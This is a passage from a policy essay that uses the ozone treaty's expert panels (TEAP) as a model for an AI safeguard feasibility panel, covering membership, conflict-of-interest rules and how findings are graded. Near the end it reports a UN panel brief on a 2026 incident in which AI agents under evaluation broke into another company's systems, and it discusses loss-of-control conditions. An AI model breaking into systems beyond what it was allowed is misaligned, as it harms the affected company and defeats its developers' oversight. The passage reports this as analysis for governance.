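Industry concentration would be a more serious problem for an AI panel than it was for the ozone panels. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. CFC production was also concentrated, but the ozone panels could still do their work, mainly because so many other companies used the chemicals and understood them. An AI panel would have fewer knowledgeable outsiders to draw on.

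Industry concentration can also help. Parson argues that in an industry with few producers, the main obstacle to a costly improvement is often that the first company to adopt it loses business to the others. The companies can avoid this by adopting it together. Joint adoption might suit a filter that makes a chatbot slightly slower or more annoying, although the developers would need legal permission to plan it.

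A more serious worry is that AI companies compete too hard to share what they know. Parson warns that panel members hold back information when a finding could determine whether a particular company's technology succeeds. He left gas turbines and solar cells off his list of promising subjects for climate panels because a more efficient design can decide who wins the market.

An AI panel could choose its subjects the same way. It should avoid the methods companies use to train their most capable models. Filters that block dangerous questions about viruses look like a safer subject, because few customers choose a chatbot based on what it refuses to answer. The panel could also ask what level of protection a type of filter can reach, without ranking companies' products. Some developers do compete on safety, though, and might still keep their best methods secret.

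Governments are a harder problem, because many treat AI as a source of economic and military power. The ozone panels had some experience of this. TEAP had a senior member for military issues, Thomas Morehouse, whose employer worked only for the US Department of Defense. National rivalry was also part of the methyl bromide dispute. GAO reported that American growers feared foreign competitors would gain an unfair advantage if they could keep using the pesticide after the US ban. But that dispute was about growing crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and a government that worries about losing a military lead will be much less willing to let its companies talk.

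Experts from rival countries can at least sit on the same body. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Russia's Sberbank on the UN Scientific Panel on AI, along with the founder of China's Alibaba Cloud, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that a feasibility panel could work the same way, because the UN panel reviews published research, which does not require anyone to reveal how often their employer's filter fails.

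The panel could still start if a major country refused to take part. Parson expected a climate panel to be useful even with the United States outside the regime, because American companies operating in other countries would have to meet the rules there. The same could be true of AI developers that sell abroad, unless their government forbids them to send staff. The panel would probably have to avoid tests that reveal military abilities, and accept knowing less about those abilities.

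### A sample working group

Below is one possible working group for the virus filter. It has 20 members, the usual size of an ozone committee.

| Seats | Members | What they know | Where their interests may pull them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leading developers | What filters cost and how often they fail in daily use | Towards a standard they already meet |
| 2 | Developers that publish their weights | Which safeguards survive once users download a model | Against rules that name filters |
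| 2 | Cloud companies | What it costs to filter many different models | Towards a service they can sell |
| 2 | Safety vendors | How competing filters and tests perform | Towards strict rules, or towards pleasing their customers |
| 4 | A bank, a hospital, a university biology department and a small software company | Which legitimate questions filters block | Against anything that slows their work |
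| 4 | Independent researchers who try to break filters | How filters fail | Towards finding every filter weak |
| 3 | Government experts on biosecurity and technical standards | Which answers would really help someone grow a virus | Towards their government's policy |

Eleven of the 20 members work for companies, counting the bank and the small software company. That is 55 per cent, slightly more than the ozone panels' 47 per cent. Only five come from developers. No company should hold more than one seat, because a firm that both develops models and runs a cloud business could otherwise fill two.

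Because TEAP works by consensus, having a member who can catch a bad claim matters more than how many members each group has. If a developer says a filter is too expensive, the cloud companies can check the figure. The independent researchers can test a vendor's claim that nobody can get past its product, and the biologists will soon find out if it refuses ordinary coursework. All members would have to disclose their interests, and some would have to stay out of particular discussions.

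Members should come from many countries. TEAP wanted geographical balance because a technology that suits one region may be unavailable or illegal in another. Language also matters for AI, since a filter that catches a question in English may miss it in Swahili.

The experts should probably serve short terms. By 1997, 41 people had served on TEAP itself, and 13 of them had stayed for only one report. Knowledge of AI safeguards goes out of date faster than knowledge of refrigeration, so two-year terms might be about right, with half the group changing each year.

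Recruiting can't give the group a way to verify a developer's claims about its own systems. If a developer says its filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000, no other member has the records to check. Having three leading developers in the group helps a little, because the other two will know whether the number sounds plausible.

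## Handling experts' conflicts of interest

Eleven of the 20 people in that working group draw a salary from a company that a rule on filters could help or hurt. The panel can't do without them, so it needs rules on what they must disclose and when they must leave the room.

TEAP has faced conflicts of interest from the start. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a code of conduct for it in 1996, revised the code in 2006, and replaced it in 2012 with the much more detailed rules of Decision XXIV/8, which still apply.

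### TEAP's rules, step by step

Every member must agree in writing to follow the rules. The Ozone Secretariat's published text defines a conflict of interest as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity, appears to impair it, or gives someone an unfair advantage. The test doesn't depend on the member's own view of his honesty, so a refrigeration engineer whose wife owns shares in a refrigerant maker could have a conflict even if he has never thought about them.

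Members disclose their interests once a year and report any material change within 30 days. They must also disclose who pays for their participation. The decision lists examples of what to declare: patents, shares, research grants, jobs and directorships (paid or unpaid), and advice to a government on the treaty. Shares in a mutual fund don't count if the member has no say in what the fund buys.

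Members may keep an interest secret on four grounds: national security or public safety, a court case, future patent rights, and commercial, government or industrial confidentiality. Those who do must declare that they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

Strong opinions are not conflicts of interest. The parties expected members to disagree and wanted the committees to balance their views. Past interests that can no longer affect a member's judgement don't count either, nor do interests that might arise later, such as a job the member is thinking of applying for next year. A job application that is already pending counts as a current interest.

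When someone raises a possible conflict, the procedure has up to three stages:

1. The member and the co-chairs try to settle it by talking. They can consult an advisory body made up of officers of the parties' own meetings.
2. If they get stuck, TEAP can ask the head of the Ozone Secretariat to choose an outside mediator.
3. If that fails too, TEAP can vote to recuse one of its members from a defined area of work, by three-quarters of the others. For an ordinary committee member, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP, where recusal again needs three-quarters.

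On a panel of 20, recusing a member takes 15 of the other 19 votes, so five members can block it. TEAP needs only a two-thirds vote to dismiss a member altogether. A high threshold for recusal makes some sense when competitors sit on the same panel, because a company's rivals might otherwise vote its engineer out of the discussion that matters most.

TEAP can exclude a member from both discussion and decision, exclude them from the decision only, or make another arrangement that fits the case. Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the group asks. This last rule may be the most useful one for an AI panel, because the group can draw on an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a say in the finding.

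### How the rules grew

The 1996 code, part of the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, already required yearly disclosure of business and financial interests, and of any company funding for a member's participation. It did not mention government interests. It had no procedure for recusal, so the only formal sanction was dismissal.

Conflicts of interest became a problem when the methyl bromide committee began to judge countries' requests to keep using the pesticide, because a favourable recommendation was now worth money to particular growers. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) sets out the committee's rules, which sorted interests into 13 categories, from working for the applicant to merely living in the country that applied. A member with an interest might have to leave the room, might stay but speak only to answer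 technical questions, or might take part as usual. Members listed their interests in each request on a form, and the co-chairs checked it and recorded what action they took.

Governments then argued over the categories, and much of the dispute was about officials. In the June 2004 membership list, 21 of the 39 members had a government affiliation and only two were listed as fumigators. Under the committee's rules, a member who worked for the authority that submitted a request could still take full part in judging it, provided he had no other connection with it.

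UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) records the rival proposals. Australia and Poland wanted such members to stay silent unless asked. The United States wanted the same for members who advised their governments on negotiating positions, and for anyone working for an interest that an exemption could harm. The second group would presumably have included employees of companies selling alternatives, which had the strongest commercial reason to oppose exemptions. Canada wanted to cover partners' financial interests and let the Meeting of the Parties suspend experts. Each proposal would have silenced a different group, and governments designing an AI panel should expect the same kind of dispute.

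The parties settled some of this in 2006. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19* required members to also consider government interests and the interests of partners and dependants. Co-chairs could ask a member to participate less or not at all. But a conflict arose only if an interest "would influence" the expert's work, which is hard to prove, and alleging it insults the expert. The reasonable-person test of 2012 avoids that accusation. Much of the 2012 wording matches the policy that the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had approved a year earlier.

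The 2012 rules also dropped a 2006 requirement that TEAP publish a short yearly account of the conflicts that had come up and how it had resolved them.

### What members declare, and whether anyone steps aside

The declarations are public. Daniel Verdonik co-chairs the committee on fire suppression, which deals with halons and their replacements. In his 2026 declaration, on the Ozone Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* page, he states that he is a vice president of the consulting company Jensen Hughes and owns shares in it. The company works for governments and businesses on halons and their alternatives, and he also advises the US government on halon policy. The US government and the Halon Alternatives Research Corporation, a non-profit industry coalition, pay for his work on the committee. He names the coalition's recent contributors, including BP Exploration Alaska, ConocoPhillips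 Alaska and the chemical company Chemours.

Another committee member, Yu Bohong, runs a Shanghai company that makes fire-extinguishing agents. He declares a small shareholding in it and patents on the manufacture of HFCs. The company pays part of the cost of his participation.

The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page shows government interests too. Bella Maranion, a co-chair of TEAP, works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which funds her participation and carries out the treaty in the United States. Her co-chair Ashley Woodcock, a professor of respiratory medicine, chairs a unit that runs trials of new inhaled treatments. He also lists a fee from GlaxoSmithKline for a talk in 2014, although the rules on past interests don't seem to require it.

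Nothing in these declarations suggests that anyone has behaved badly. Disclosure is still useful when a member with patents and shares stays on the committee. Colleagues know whose claims to question hardest, and a government can read a finding on oil-field halons knowing that oil companies helped pay for a co-chair's time. Members are probably also more careful because everyone knows where their money comes from.

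But the interest remains. The declarations give almost no sums, so a reader can't tell a small shareholding from a large one. They aren't linked to particular findings, so outsiders can't see who worked on which passage. There is also little sign that anyone checked them closely. The general manager of an Egyptian fire-protection company describes its work on halon alternatives, then states under "employment" that he holds no position in any entity with an interest in the subject. This is probably a mistake, since he had disclosed the job a few lines earlier, but nobody corrected it.

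Disclosure on its own is therefore a weak protection. It needs either members with opposed interests who will use the information, or recusal.

No named case of recusal appears in TEAP's rules, the 2004 review papers or these declarations. Experts may still have stepped aside without any public record, since the methyl bromide co-chairs kept the completed forms themselves and the advisory body's advice is confidential. Any public record of a recusal is most likely in the yearly accounts that TEAP had to give the parties under the 2006 rules.

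The public rules and declarations don't show how well TEAP's recusal procedure works. The procedure also played no part in the Montreal Protocol's greatest success, because industrialised countries gave up most of their CFCs in the 1990s, before the procedure existed.

### The dispute over the UN Scientific Panel on AI

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has much less detailed rules. A June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The resolution that the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted in August requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's service, but omits those three adjectives.

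Governments left open what should happen after a member of the UN's AI panel discloses a conflict of interest. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that they could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and the panel's leaders had to work out the procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, also questions whether the UN panel can stay independent of big technology companies when four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

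The United Nations list of members confirms that count. It also includes founders of smaller AI companies, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing. The list gives short biographies but no declarations of interest, so it doesn't show which members own shares in which companies.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine worried that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates.

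A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They note that the report names the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it includes no declarations of interest by individual members. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations, set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pool its funding so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work.

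The critics also have ties, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

In its FAQ, the United Nations says that panel members must disclose their interests, that the staff who support the panel do not direct its scientific work, and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. This answers part of the criticism, because Tucker and colleagues had called it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do IPCC summaries, which they approve line by line. It doesn't answer the complaint about members' interests, because requiring members to tell the UN about a conflict doesn't let outsiders judge it.

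The argument reached the press in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses, and linked the panel to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UN's documents neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The member list shows nobody employed by either company, but the allegation is about donors, and neither the list nor the FAQ gives details of members' grants or investments. An acknowledgement of conflicts would not by itself show that they had affected the report, because the resolution assumes that some members will have conflicts to disclose. The UN could largely settle the allegation by publishing the declarations.

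### How other bodies do it

The IPCC (2024) keeps its members' conflict-of-interest forms confidential and has officials review them before an author starts work. Hard cases go to a standing committee that includes two people with legal expertise. An author can resolve a conflict by selling the investment that causes it or stepping back from the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases, the committee may let an author with an unresolved conflict continue because nobody else could make the same contribution, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing it. This exception would suit an AI panel well, since only a few people may have the necessary experience with some safeguards.

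Tucker and colleagues describe two more open systems. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, puts individual experts' forms in a searchable public database.

The EU excludes experts with certain industry ties from the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). An earlier draft of the rules also ruled out "financial or other interests" in such companies, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. ICCL had pressed for strict rules, arguing in *The hazard of industry influence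 on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had put so much money into think tanks and universities that the Commission could not possibly manage the conflicts, and that companies would challenge decisions in court if the panel looked biased.

That is a good argument for a panel that helps officials enforce a law against particular companies, but a weaker one for a feasibility panel, which depends on what companies know. TEAP's approach of admitting company experts but limiting what they can decide seems better there.

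### An engineer with unvested shares

TEAP has never handled an AI case, so this example is invented. An engineer works for a large AI developer that sells its virus filter to other companies. She has $2 million in unvested shares, which she will receive over the next two years if she stays with the developer. Governments ask her working group whether small companies could use the filter, and a favourable finding could lead to a rule that brings her employer many new customers.

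| TEAP rule | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Reasonable-person test | She has a conflict, because her pay and her shares come from a company that would gain from the finding. |
| Yearly disclosure | She declares her job. TEAP's examples include shares but don't mention unvested ones, so she might argue that hers are only a possible future interest. |
| Updates within 30 days | She reports any new grant of shares. It is unclear whether she must report that the old ones have doubled in value. |
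| Who pays for participation | She declares that her employer pays her salary and travel. |
| Right to withhold | If her employer is secretly buying a filter company, she may keep that to herself, but she must declare that she is withholding something and stay out of all work on filters. |
| Opinions and past interests | Her belief that filters beat other safeguards doesn't count. Nor would a job she left last year, if she kept no shares. |
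| Consultation, mediation and vote | The co-chairs talk to her first. If that fails they can recuse her, and she can appeal to the full panel. |
| Degree of recusal | She should stay out of both the discussion and the decision on her employer's filter. |
| Answering questions | Her colleagues can still ask her how often the filter fails and what it costs to run. |

This seems a sensible result for one company's product, but the decision is harder when governments ask about filters in general. Nine of the 20 seats in the working group belong to developers, cloud companies and safety vendors, all of which sell filters or might start to. If the panel recused all nine, nobody left would have run a filter for millions of users. For general findings, the panel would do better to let them take part and rely on their rivals to challenge them.

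### What AI would change

**Equity.** The panel should state that unvested shares and stock options are current interests. The IPCC form already asks about stock options, but one of the IPCC's remedies, selling the investment, doesn't work for someone who doesn't own the shares yet. Members should also estimate how much they stand to gain. If the finding raised the large developer's value by 1 per cent, the engineer's $2 million in shares would gain $20,000. An employee with $200,000 in shares of a small company that sells only filters could gain $200,000 if the finding doubled the company's value. Because the size of a shareholding is a poor guide to the size of the conflict, the panel could publish each member's possible gain in broad bands.

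An academic with no link to any AI company may still depend on a foundation whose donor made a fortune from one. TEAP's rules cover grants for related research but don't require members to trace the money to its source. Verdonik's declaration is a good model because he names the companies behind the coalition that funds him. Academics on an AI panel could likewise name the donors behind their largest grants, as far as they know them. ICCL is probably right that such money is widespread, which makes a ban impractical and disclosure more important. The panel should also publish its own donors, the amounts they give and any conditions they attach.

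**Government employment.** TEAP bars current representatives of a party but admits government employees, and Maranion declares that she doesn't advise on significant policy issues. This separation from policy would be harder to maintain in AI, where the same government may regulate a developer, buy its models and want it to beat foreign rivals. The Australian and Polish proposal of 2004 would work here. When the panel was judging a request from their own government, or a product that government buys or funds, officials would speak only if asked.

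**Secrecy.** The members whose ozone declarations are described above state that they have withheld nothing. So does another member of the fire-suppression committee, who advises the Swedish armed forces. AI company employees could rarely be so open, because they often know about their employers' unannounced products and deals. If they had to either reveal secrets or leave the discussion, the panel could lose the people it most needs.

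A small conflict committee could hear these secrets in confidence, much as the IPCC's does, and announce only that a member has an undisclosed interest and which work that member must stay out of. Members who can't tell even that committee, as might happen with military projects, would still be excluded entirely. The panel should also bring back the annual report on conflicts that the 2006 rules required TEAP to give its parties, with the name of each recused member and the finding concerned. Without it, a government reading a favourable report on a filter can't tell whether the seller's engineer helped write the report.

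## Gathering evidence and reaching a finding

Once the working group on virus filters has its members and knows who must stay out of which discussion, these twenty people with different employers must read the evidence, argue about it and agree on a statement that governments can act on.

### How a committee reaches a finding

TEAP's current rules are in the 2012 decision that also covers conflicts of interest. According to the Ozone Secretariat text, committees meet without observers. Anyone can present information if they give notice, and the committee can invite them to speak. Only members and people they designate may see the drafts. A company that makes a fire-fighting chemical can therefore argue its case, but it can't watch the members discuss it or learn which of them changed their minds.

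The members then write their report by consensus. The rules don't define consensus, but they require the report to reflect minority views, so a member who disagrees has an alternative to blocking the whole text.

The report goes to TEAP, which can make editorial and factual corrections if the committee's co-chairs agree. Otherwise, TEAP must send the report to the parties unchanged, though it can attach comments if it disagrees with the committee. After publication, any member of the public can send comments to the co-chairs, who must reply as early as possible. TEAP can consider any comments they leave unanswered.

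Outside experts also check much of the work. According to UNEP, 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the 1989 technology review, and even more reviewed it. UNEP says that a decade later the wider technical community still reviewed most of the committees' assessments, while TEAP reviewed its own reports internally.

In the methyl bromide dispute of 1997, 22 members complained that someone had rewritten their draft. A rule against rewriting is useful for preventing this, but the present rule restrains only TEAP, and co-chairs can still agree to a "factual" correction without asking the other members. An AI panel could prevent such changes by having every member confirm the final text before it leaves the working group.

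### Why governments should not edit the text

The IPCC works very differently. According to Parson's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, large teams, mostly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, write its chapters on cutting emissions. The drafts go through long rounds of scientific and government review, and the IPCC documents every comment and reply. Government representatives then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line.

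Parson accepts that this process serves good purposes, including transparency and democratic accountability, but he objects to using it to judge technology. He says it is slow and unwieldy, gives governments control over the part of the report that most people read, and organizes chapters by broad theme rather than by industry. An engineer who knows how to cut emissions from one kind of factory has no obvious chapter to contribute to. Few company experts took part, and Parson found the results too general to help governments or companies.

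But he rates the IPCC's reports on atmospheric science highly, even though they went through the same line-by-line approval, so that procedure evidently doesn't ruin a report by itself. The difference probably lies in who holds the knowledge. Atmospheric scientists publish what they know, and assessing published research is close to their normal work, whereas much of what a company's engineers know is unpublished.

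Government approval of findings would do more damage in AI, though this is inference. If governments could edit a finding that a filter costs small companies 5 per cent of revenue, a company that disliked the figure could lobby its government instead of defending its own figure to 19 other experts. Going without approval has a drawback, because a government finds it harder to disown a sentence it has approved. TEAP's arrangement still seems better for a feasibility panel, but the panel should follow the IPCC in publishing reviewers' comments and its replies once the report is out.

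### Halons

In 1986 people widely believed that every use of halons in fire protection was essential, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Halon and Halon Replacements*. Three years later, the first halon committee split over a full phase-out, with some members supporting at most a 60 per cent cut. UNEP's July 1989 draft gave governments the more limited finding that users could cut consumption by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997 if they kept halons for essential uses and managed existing supplies carefully.

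Governments then phased out halon production in steps. In 1989 the head of UNEP proposed a 50 per cent cut by 1995 and a date for complete phase-out, according to UNEP's *Final Report*. The parties agreed in 1990 to make that cut and to end production by 2000, except for essential uses, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1990). By November 1991 UNEP was listing an end to halons before 1997 as an option. In 1992 the parties brought the date forward, and industrialised countries stopped production on 1 January 1994, with little disruption.

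With no perfect replacement for halon, people looked more closely at how it was being released. Firefighting caused less than 10 per cent of emissions, and far more escaped during tests, training and accidents. Computer manufacturers confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, although halon advertisements claimed otherwise. Insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings with other kinds of fire protection.

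The committee also found it more useful to ask how long existing halon could meet needs. Halon can be stored in cylinders for decades, and others can use it when its owner no longer needs it. A ban on production therefore leaves a large stock, which the industry calls the "bank". In 1991 the committee estimated that the bank of halon 1301, which is common in fixed systems, would cover maintenance for at least 40 years after production ended.

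Several countries nevertheless asked for permission to make or import new halon in 1994. The committee compared their requests with the bank, using the figures in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993):

| | World stock, end of 1993 (tonnes) | Available for recycling in 1994 (tonnes) | Total requests for 1994 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon 1301 | 66,000 | 5,400 | Under 200 |
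| Halon 1211 | 69,000 | 1,200 | About 85 |

The committee unanimously found that no exemption was justified. It acknowledged that the countries had not supplied enough information for a detailed analysis of each fire risk, but it didn't need one because the requests came to less than a tenth of what owners would retire in one year. TEAP endorsed the finding in its summary. By 1998 the parties had approved only one production exemption, for a third type of halon, according to UNEP's *1998 Assessment Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1998).

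The estimate of how long the bank would last is less certain. Aircraft still depend on halon 1301. According to UNEP's *Annex VI*, Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the committee, told the parties in 2018 that supplies for aviation and other long-term users would run out between 2032 and 2054. Forty years from the end of production is 2034, so the 1991 estimate may prove slightly too optimistic or much too cautious.

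The range is so wide mainly because nobody knew how much halon escapes from aircraft systems. The committee's global model assumed average emissions of 2 to 3 per cent a year. When the UN's civil aviation agency surveyed the companies that service these systems, only ten gave usable answers about losses, and the losses they reported averaged 14 per cent. Atmospheric measurements also suggested that the bank, estimated at 37,500 tonnes, could be up to 9,000 tonnes smaller. Since aircraft can fly for 40 years, Verdonik thought manufacturers were almost certainly already building some that would outlast the halon supply.

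When the parties returned to the problem in November 2025, aircraft still used halon 1301 because it lacked effective alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/4*, the parties noted that owners had trouble shipping recovered halon across borders and that some people were destroying it to earn carbon credits. They asked TEAP to report how much was left and where. A replacement for cargo compartments might soon be available, but governments were still discussing aviation's use of halon at their 2026 working group, according to IISD.

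### CFCs

Parson judged that TEAP's findings usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious, and this is easiest to test on CFCs. The 1989 panel found that the world could cut its use of the main CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. According to UNEP, production in industrialised countries fell 94 per cent by 1996, from 866,000 tonnes in 1986 to 53,000, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Judging by the same figures, most of the remaining 53,000 tonnes went to developing countries.

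Developing countries made another 109,000 tonnes in 1996. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong about what was technically possible, because the treaty did not start to limit these countries' use until 1999, and many of them had not yet had to try to reduce it.

The findings for particular industries also held up well. In 1989 the panel thought that by 2000 users could give up the CFC solvent for cleaning electronics and metal parts, and by May 1993 more than 60 manufacturers had stopped using it. The panel thought foam makers could almost eliminate CFCs by 1995, and by 1998 those in industrialised countries had done so, apart from some in former communist economies.

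Even the 1989 forecast that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs was reasonable. In 1993, according to UNEP, the price of the main new refrigerant in Japan was approaching three to five times the 1986 CFC price.

Asthma inhalers were an exception. In 1997 the aerosols committee published timetables for launching CFC-free inhalers in Europe and the United States. A year later it reported that its best case was no longer possible because of technical and regulatory delays. The committee could assess the chemistry, but each new inhaler also needed approval from medical regulators.

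Judging findings this way can miss excessive pessimism. If a panel is too optimistic, users miss the deadline and everyone notices, but if it is too pessimistic, governments may set an easy target and companies may meet it, which makes the finding look accurate. TEAP's caution became visible because many companies moved faster than the law required. A feasibility panel for AI might not get such clear evidence, so it should check whether any developer has gone beyond what the panel called feasible.

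### Methyl bromide

The methyl bromide committee's 1994 report identified alternatives for over 90 per cent of uses, but it reached that figure by counting alternatives still in development. It also gave such a wide range for how far methyl bromide could be cut that a government could cite the report in support of almost any policy.

The disputed 75 per cent figure of 1997 had the precision that the first report lacked. But if the protesting members had never agreed to it, a consensus report should not have included it without also stating their dissent.

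By 1998 the committee had found existing alternatives for more than 95 per cent of the methyl bromide then in use, excluding quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which the treaty exempts. It could find none for about 2,500 tonnes a year. The two figures are consistent. UNEP puts exempt use at 15,000 tonnes, or 22 per cent of all fumigation, which leaves about 53,000 tonnes of other uses, and 2,500 tonnes is just under 5 per cent of that.

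The percentage had risen only slightly since 1994, but the claim was much stronger because the committee no longer counted alternatives still in development. It also reported finding no crop that required methyl bromide to grow successfully.

This finding applied to the world as a whole and did not establish that a strawberry grower in a particular region could buy an approved alternative next season. The committee called for a significant effort to transfer the alternatives to more places. Countries kept requesting exemptions for years, although by 2018 the requests from four countries totalled only 147 tonnes, according to UNEP. The 95 per cent figure was probably right about what treatments could do, but a poor guide to how quickly growers would adopt them.

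### Good findings and poor ones

The findings that governments could use gave an amount, a group of users and a date. The 1989 CFC finding also stated its main assumption about the new chemicals. The first methyl bromide report gave a high percentage but no usable date.

It also helped when members could settle an argument by counting. Experts can quickly compare requests for 200 tonnes of halon with a supply of 5,400 tonnes, even if they might disagree for years about whether a telephone exchange needs it. The methyl bromide committee had no single total that would decide the matter, so it had to judge thousands of combinations of crop, pest, soil and climate.

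The halon committee also benefited from returning to the same question. It was divided in 1989, had a supply estimate in 1991 and was unanimous in 1993. Its early disagreement did little harm because governments could act on the smaller cut while the committee learned more.

The committees' weakest numbers depended on things they could neither measure nor control, such as leaks from aircraft and the speed of medical regulators. An AI panel will have many numbers like that, including developers' own figures for how often their filters fail. Voluntary requests for data can yield little. An international agency sent the aviation survey through national authorities and got ten useful replies.

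A better format might not have fixed the methyl bromide committee's report, because some members wanted it to find no alternatives and could have filled in any form to support that conclusion. A precise format would at least have required them to give a numerical estimate under their own names.

### A finding on the virus filter

The rest of this design is a proposal based on the ozone record, and it has not been tested in AI. Each finding should cover one group of users and state the measure, the date, the strength of the evidence, the range of likely costs and any dissent.

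TEAP has sometimes distinguished between measures that fail and measures that nobody has properly tested. In 2018 one of its task forces rated a way of destroying methyl bromide with heat as having high potential, but did not recommend approval because nobody had measured whether the process gave off certain toxic by-products. In 1993 TEAP considered whether customs officers could identify goods that had been made with CFCs but no longer contained them. It found this infeasible for parts cleaned with CFC solvents. One theoretical method was to analyse the dirt left on a part, but TEAP reported that it knew of no study that had tried this.

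An AI panel could turn this practice into four grades:

- Grade A: several developers use the measure, and outside testers have confirmed that it does the required job.
- Grade B: outside testers have confirmed this under realistic conditions, but few developers use the measure yet.
- Grade C: only the measure's developer or seller has tested it.
- Grade D: nobody has tested it for the required job.

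Only measures graded A or B would count as technically feasible. A grade C measure might be promising, but governments should not base a deadline on it without saying so.

Here is an invented finding for small companies:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | A filter that reads every question and answer. It stops 95 of 100 attempts by skilled testers to get help growing a dangerous virus, which is the level governments have set, and blocks no more than one harmless biology question in 1,000. |
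| Users | Companies with about $20 million in annual revenue that run a chatbot on servers they control |
| Date | Feasible within 12 months of a decision, because companies must first hire specialists. The finding dates from 1 March 2027 and expires after a year, or earlier if someone publishes a reliable way round the filter. |
| Evidence | Grade B for protection. The cost figures come from two sellers and one user, and nobody has audited them. |
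| Cost | $0.8 million to $1.5 million a year, or 4 to 7.5 per cent of revenue, plus computing costs that rise with use |
| Dissent | Three of the 20 members would give protection a C, because the outside testers had only a week. Two of the three sell longer tests. All three would accept a B after a month-long test with the same result. |

The cost entry is a range because the sellers did not agree on a single figure. A panel should grade the evidence for cost separately from the evidence for protection, because a filter can have excellent test results and a price that nobody outside the company has checked.

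The dissent entry includes more than TEAP's rules require, since they leave the form of minority views open. It lists the number of dissenters, their reason, what would change their minds, and the fact that two of them could profit from longer tests. The dissenters may still be right, and the panel can find out by paying for one longer test.

If members disagree about a number, the panel should publish each group's estimate and how many members support it. Suppose 17 members think small companies need 12 months and three think they need three years. The average, about 16 months, would match no member's estimate. Governments would learn more from seeing both estimates, especially if the three dissenters are the only members who have worked at a small company.

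### Getting an answer in time

The ozone panels publish assessments every four years, and the latest are due in 2026, according to UNEP's *Establishment, organization, terms of reference*. The committees took two years to prepare their 1998 reports. An AI panel on that schedule would publish findings about filters after many companies had stopped using the models those filters were made for.

TEAP can work much faster when the parties ask a narrow question and it sets up a temporary task force. The 2018 task force on ways of destroying chemicals published its first report in April and a supplement in May. Governments then asked for more information, and the task force delivered an addendum in September.

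The halon committee was faster still in 1993. Countries had until 15 May to submit their requests, and TEAP's summary is dated 27 July, about ten weeks later. The committee already existed, it had been estimating the bank since at least 1991, and in March it had sent countries detailed guidelines on what a request should contain. An AI panel that had to recruit experts and argue about definitions after each request could not work that quickly.

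The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has shown that an international body can also respond quickly to an event in AI. The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, and it planned from the start to publish short thematic briefs between its main reports. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, assessed an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

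*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a brief that separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel found that three conditions for losing control had come together: an AI with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it treat uncertainty about that outcome as reassuring.

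That risk assessment was quick and useful, and publishing it as an advance unedited version was a sensible way for the panel to reach governments while they were meeting in New York. On safeguards, the announcement cites incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of protection in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that these may not be enough for more capable agents. It gives no costs or dates for adopting them. A feasibility panel could then ask, for instance, whether every developer could start isolating its agents during tests within six months, and what that would cost a small company.

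A standing working group could issue an interim finding within ten weeks of a request, using evidence it already has, and a full finding within six months, after outside testers have repeated the most important tests. The interim finding should include an expiry date and list the tests that nobody has repeated. If the group has only the seller's results after ten weeks, it should give a grade of C, even if governments urgently want a B.

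## Judging whether AI safeguards are feasible

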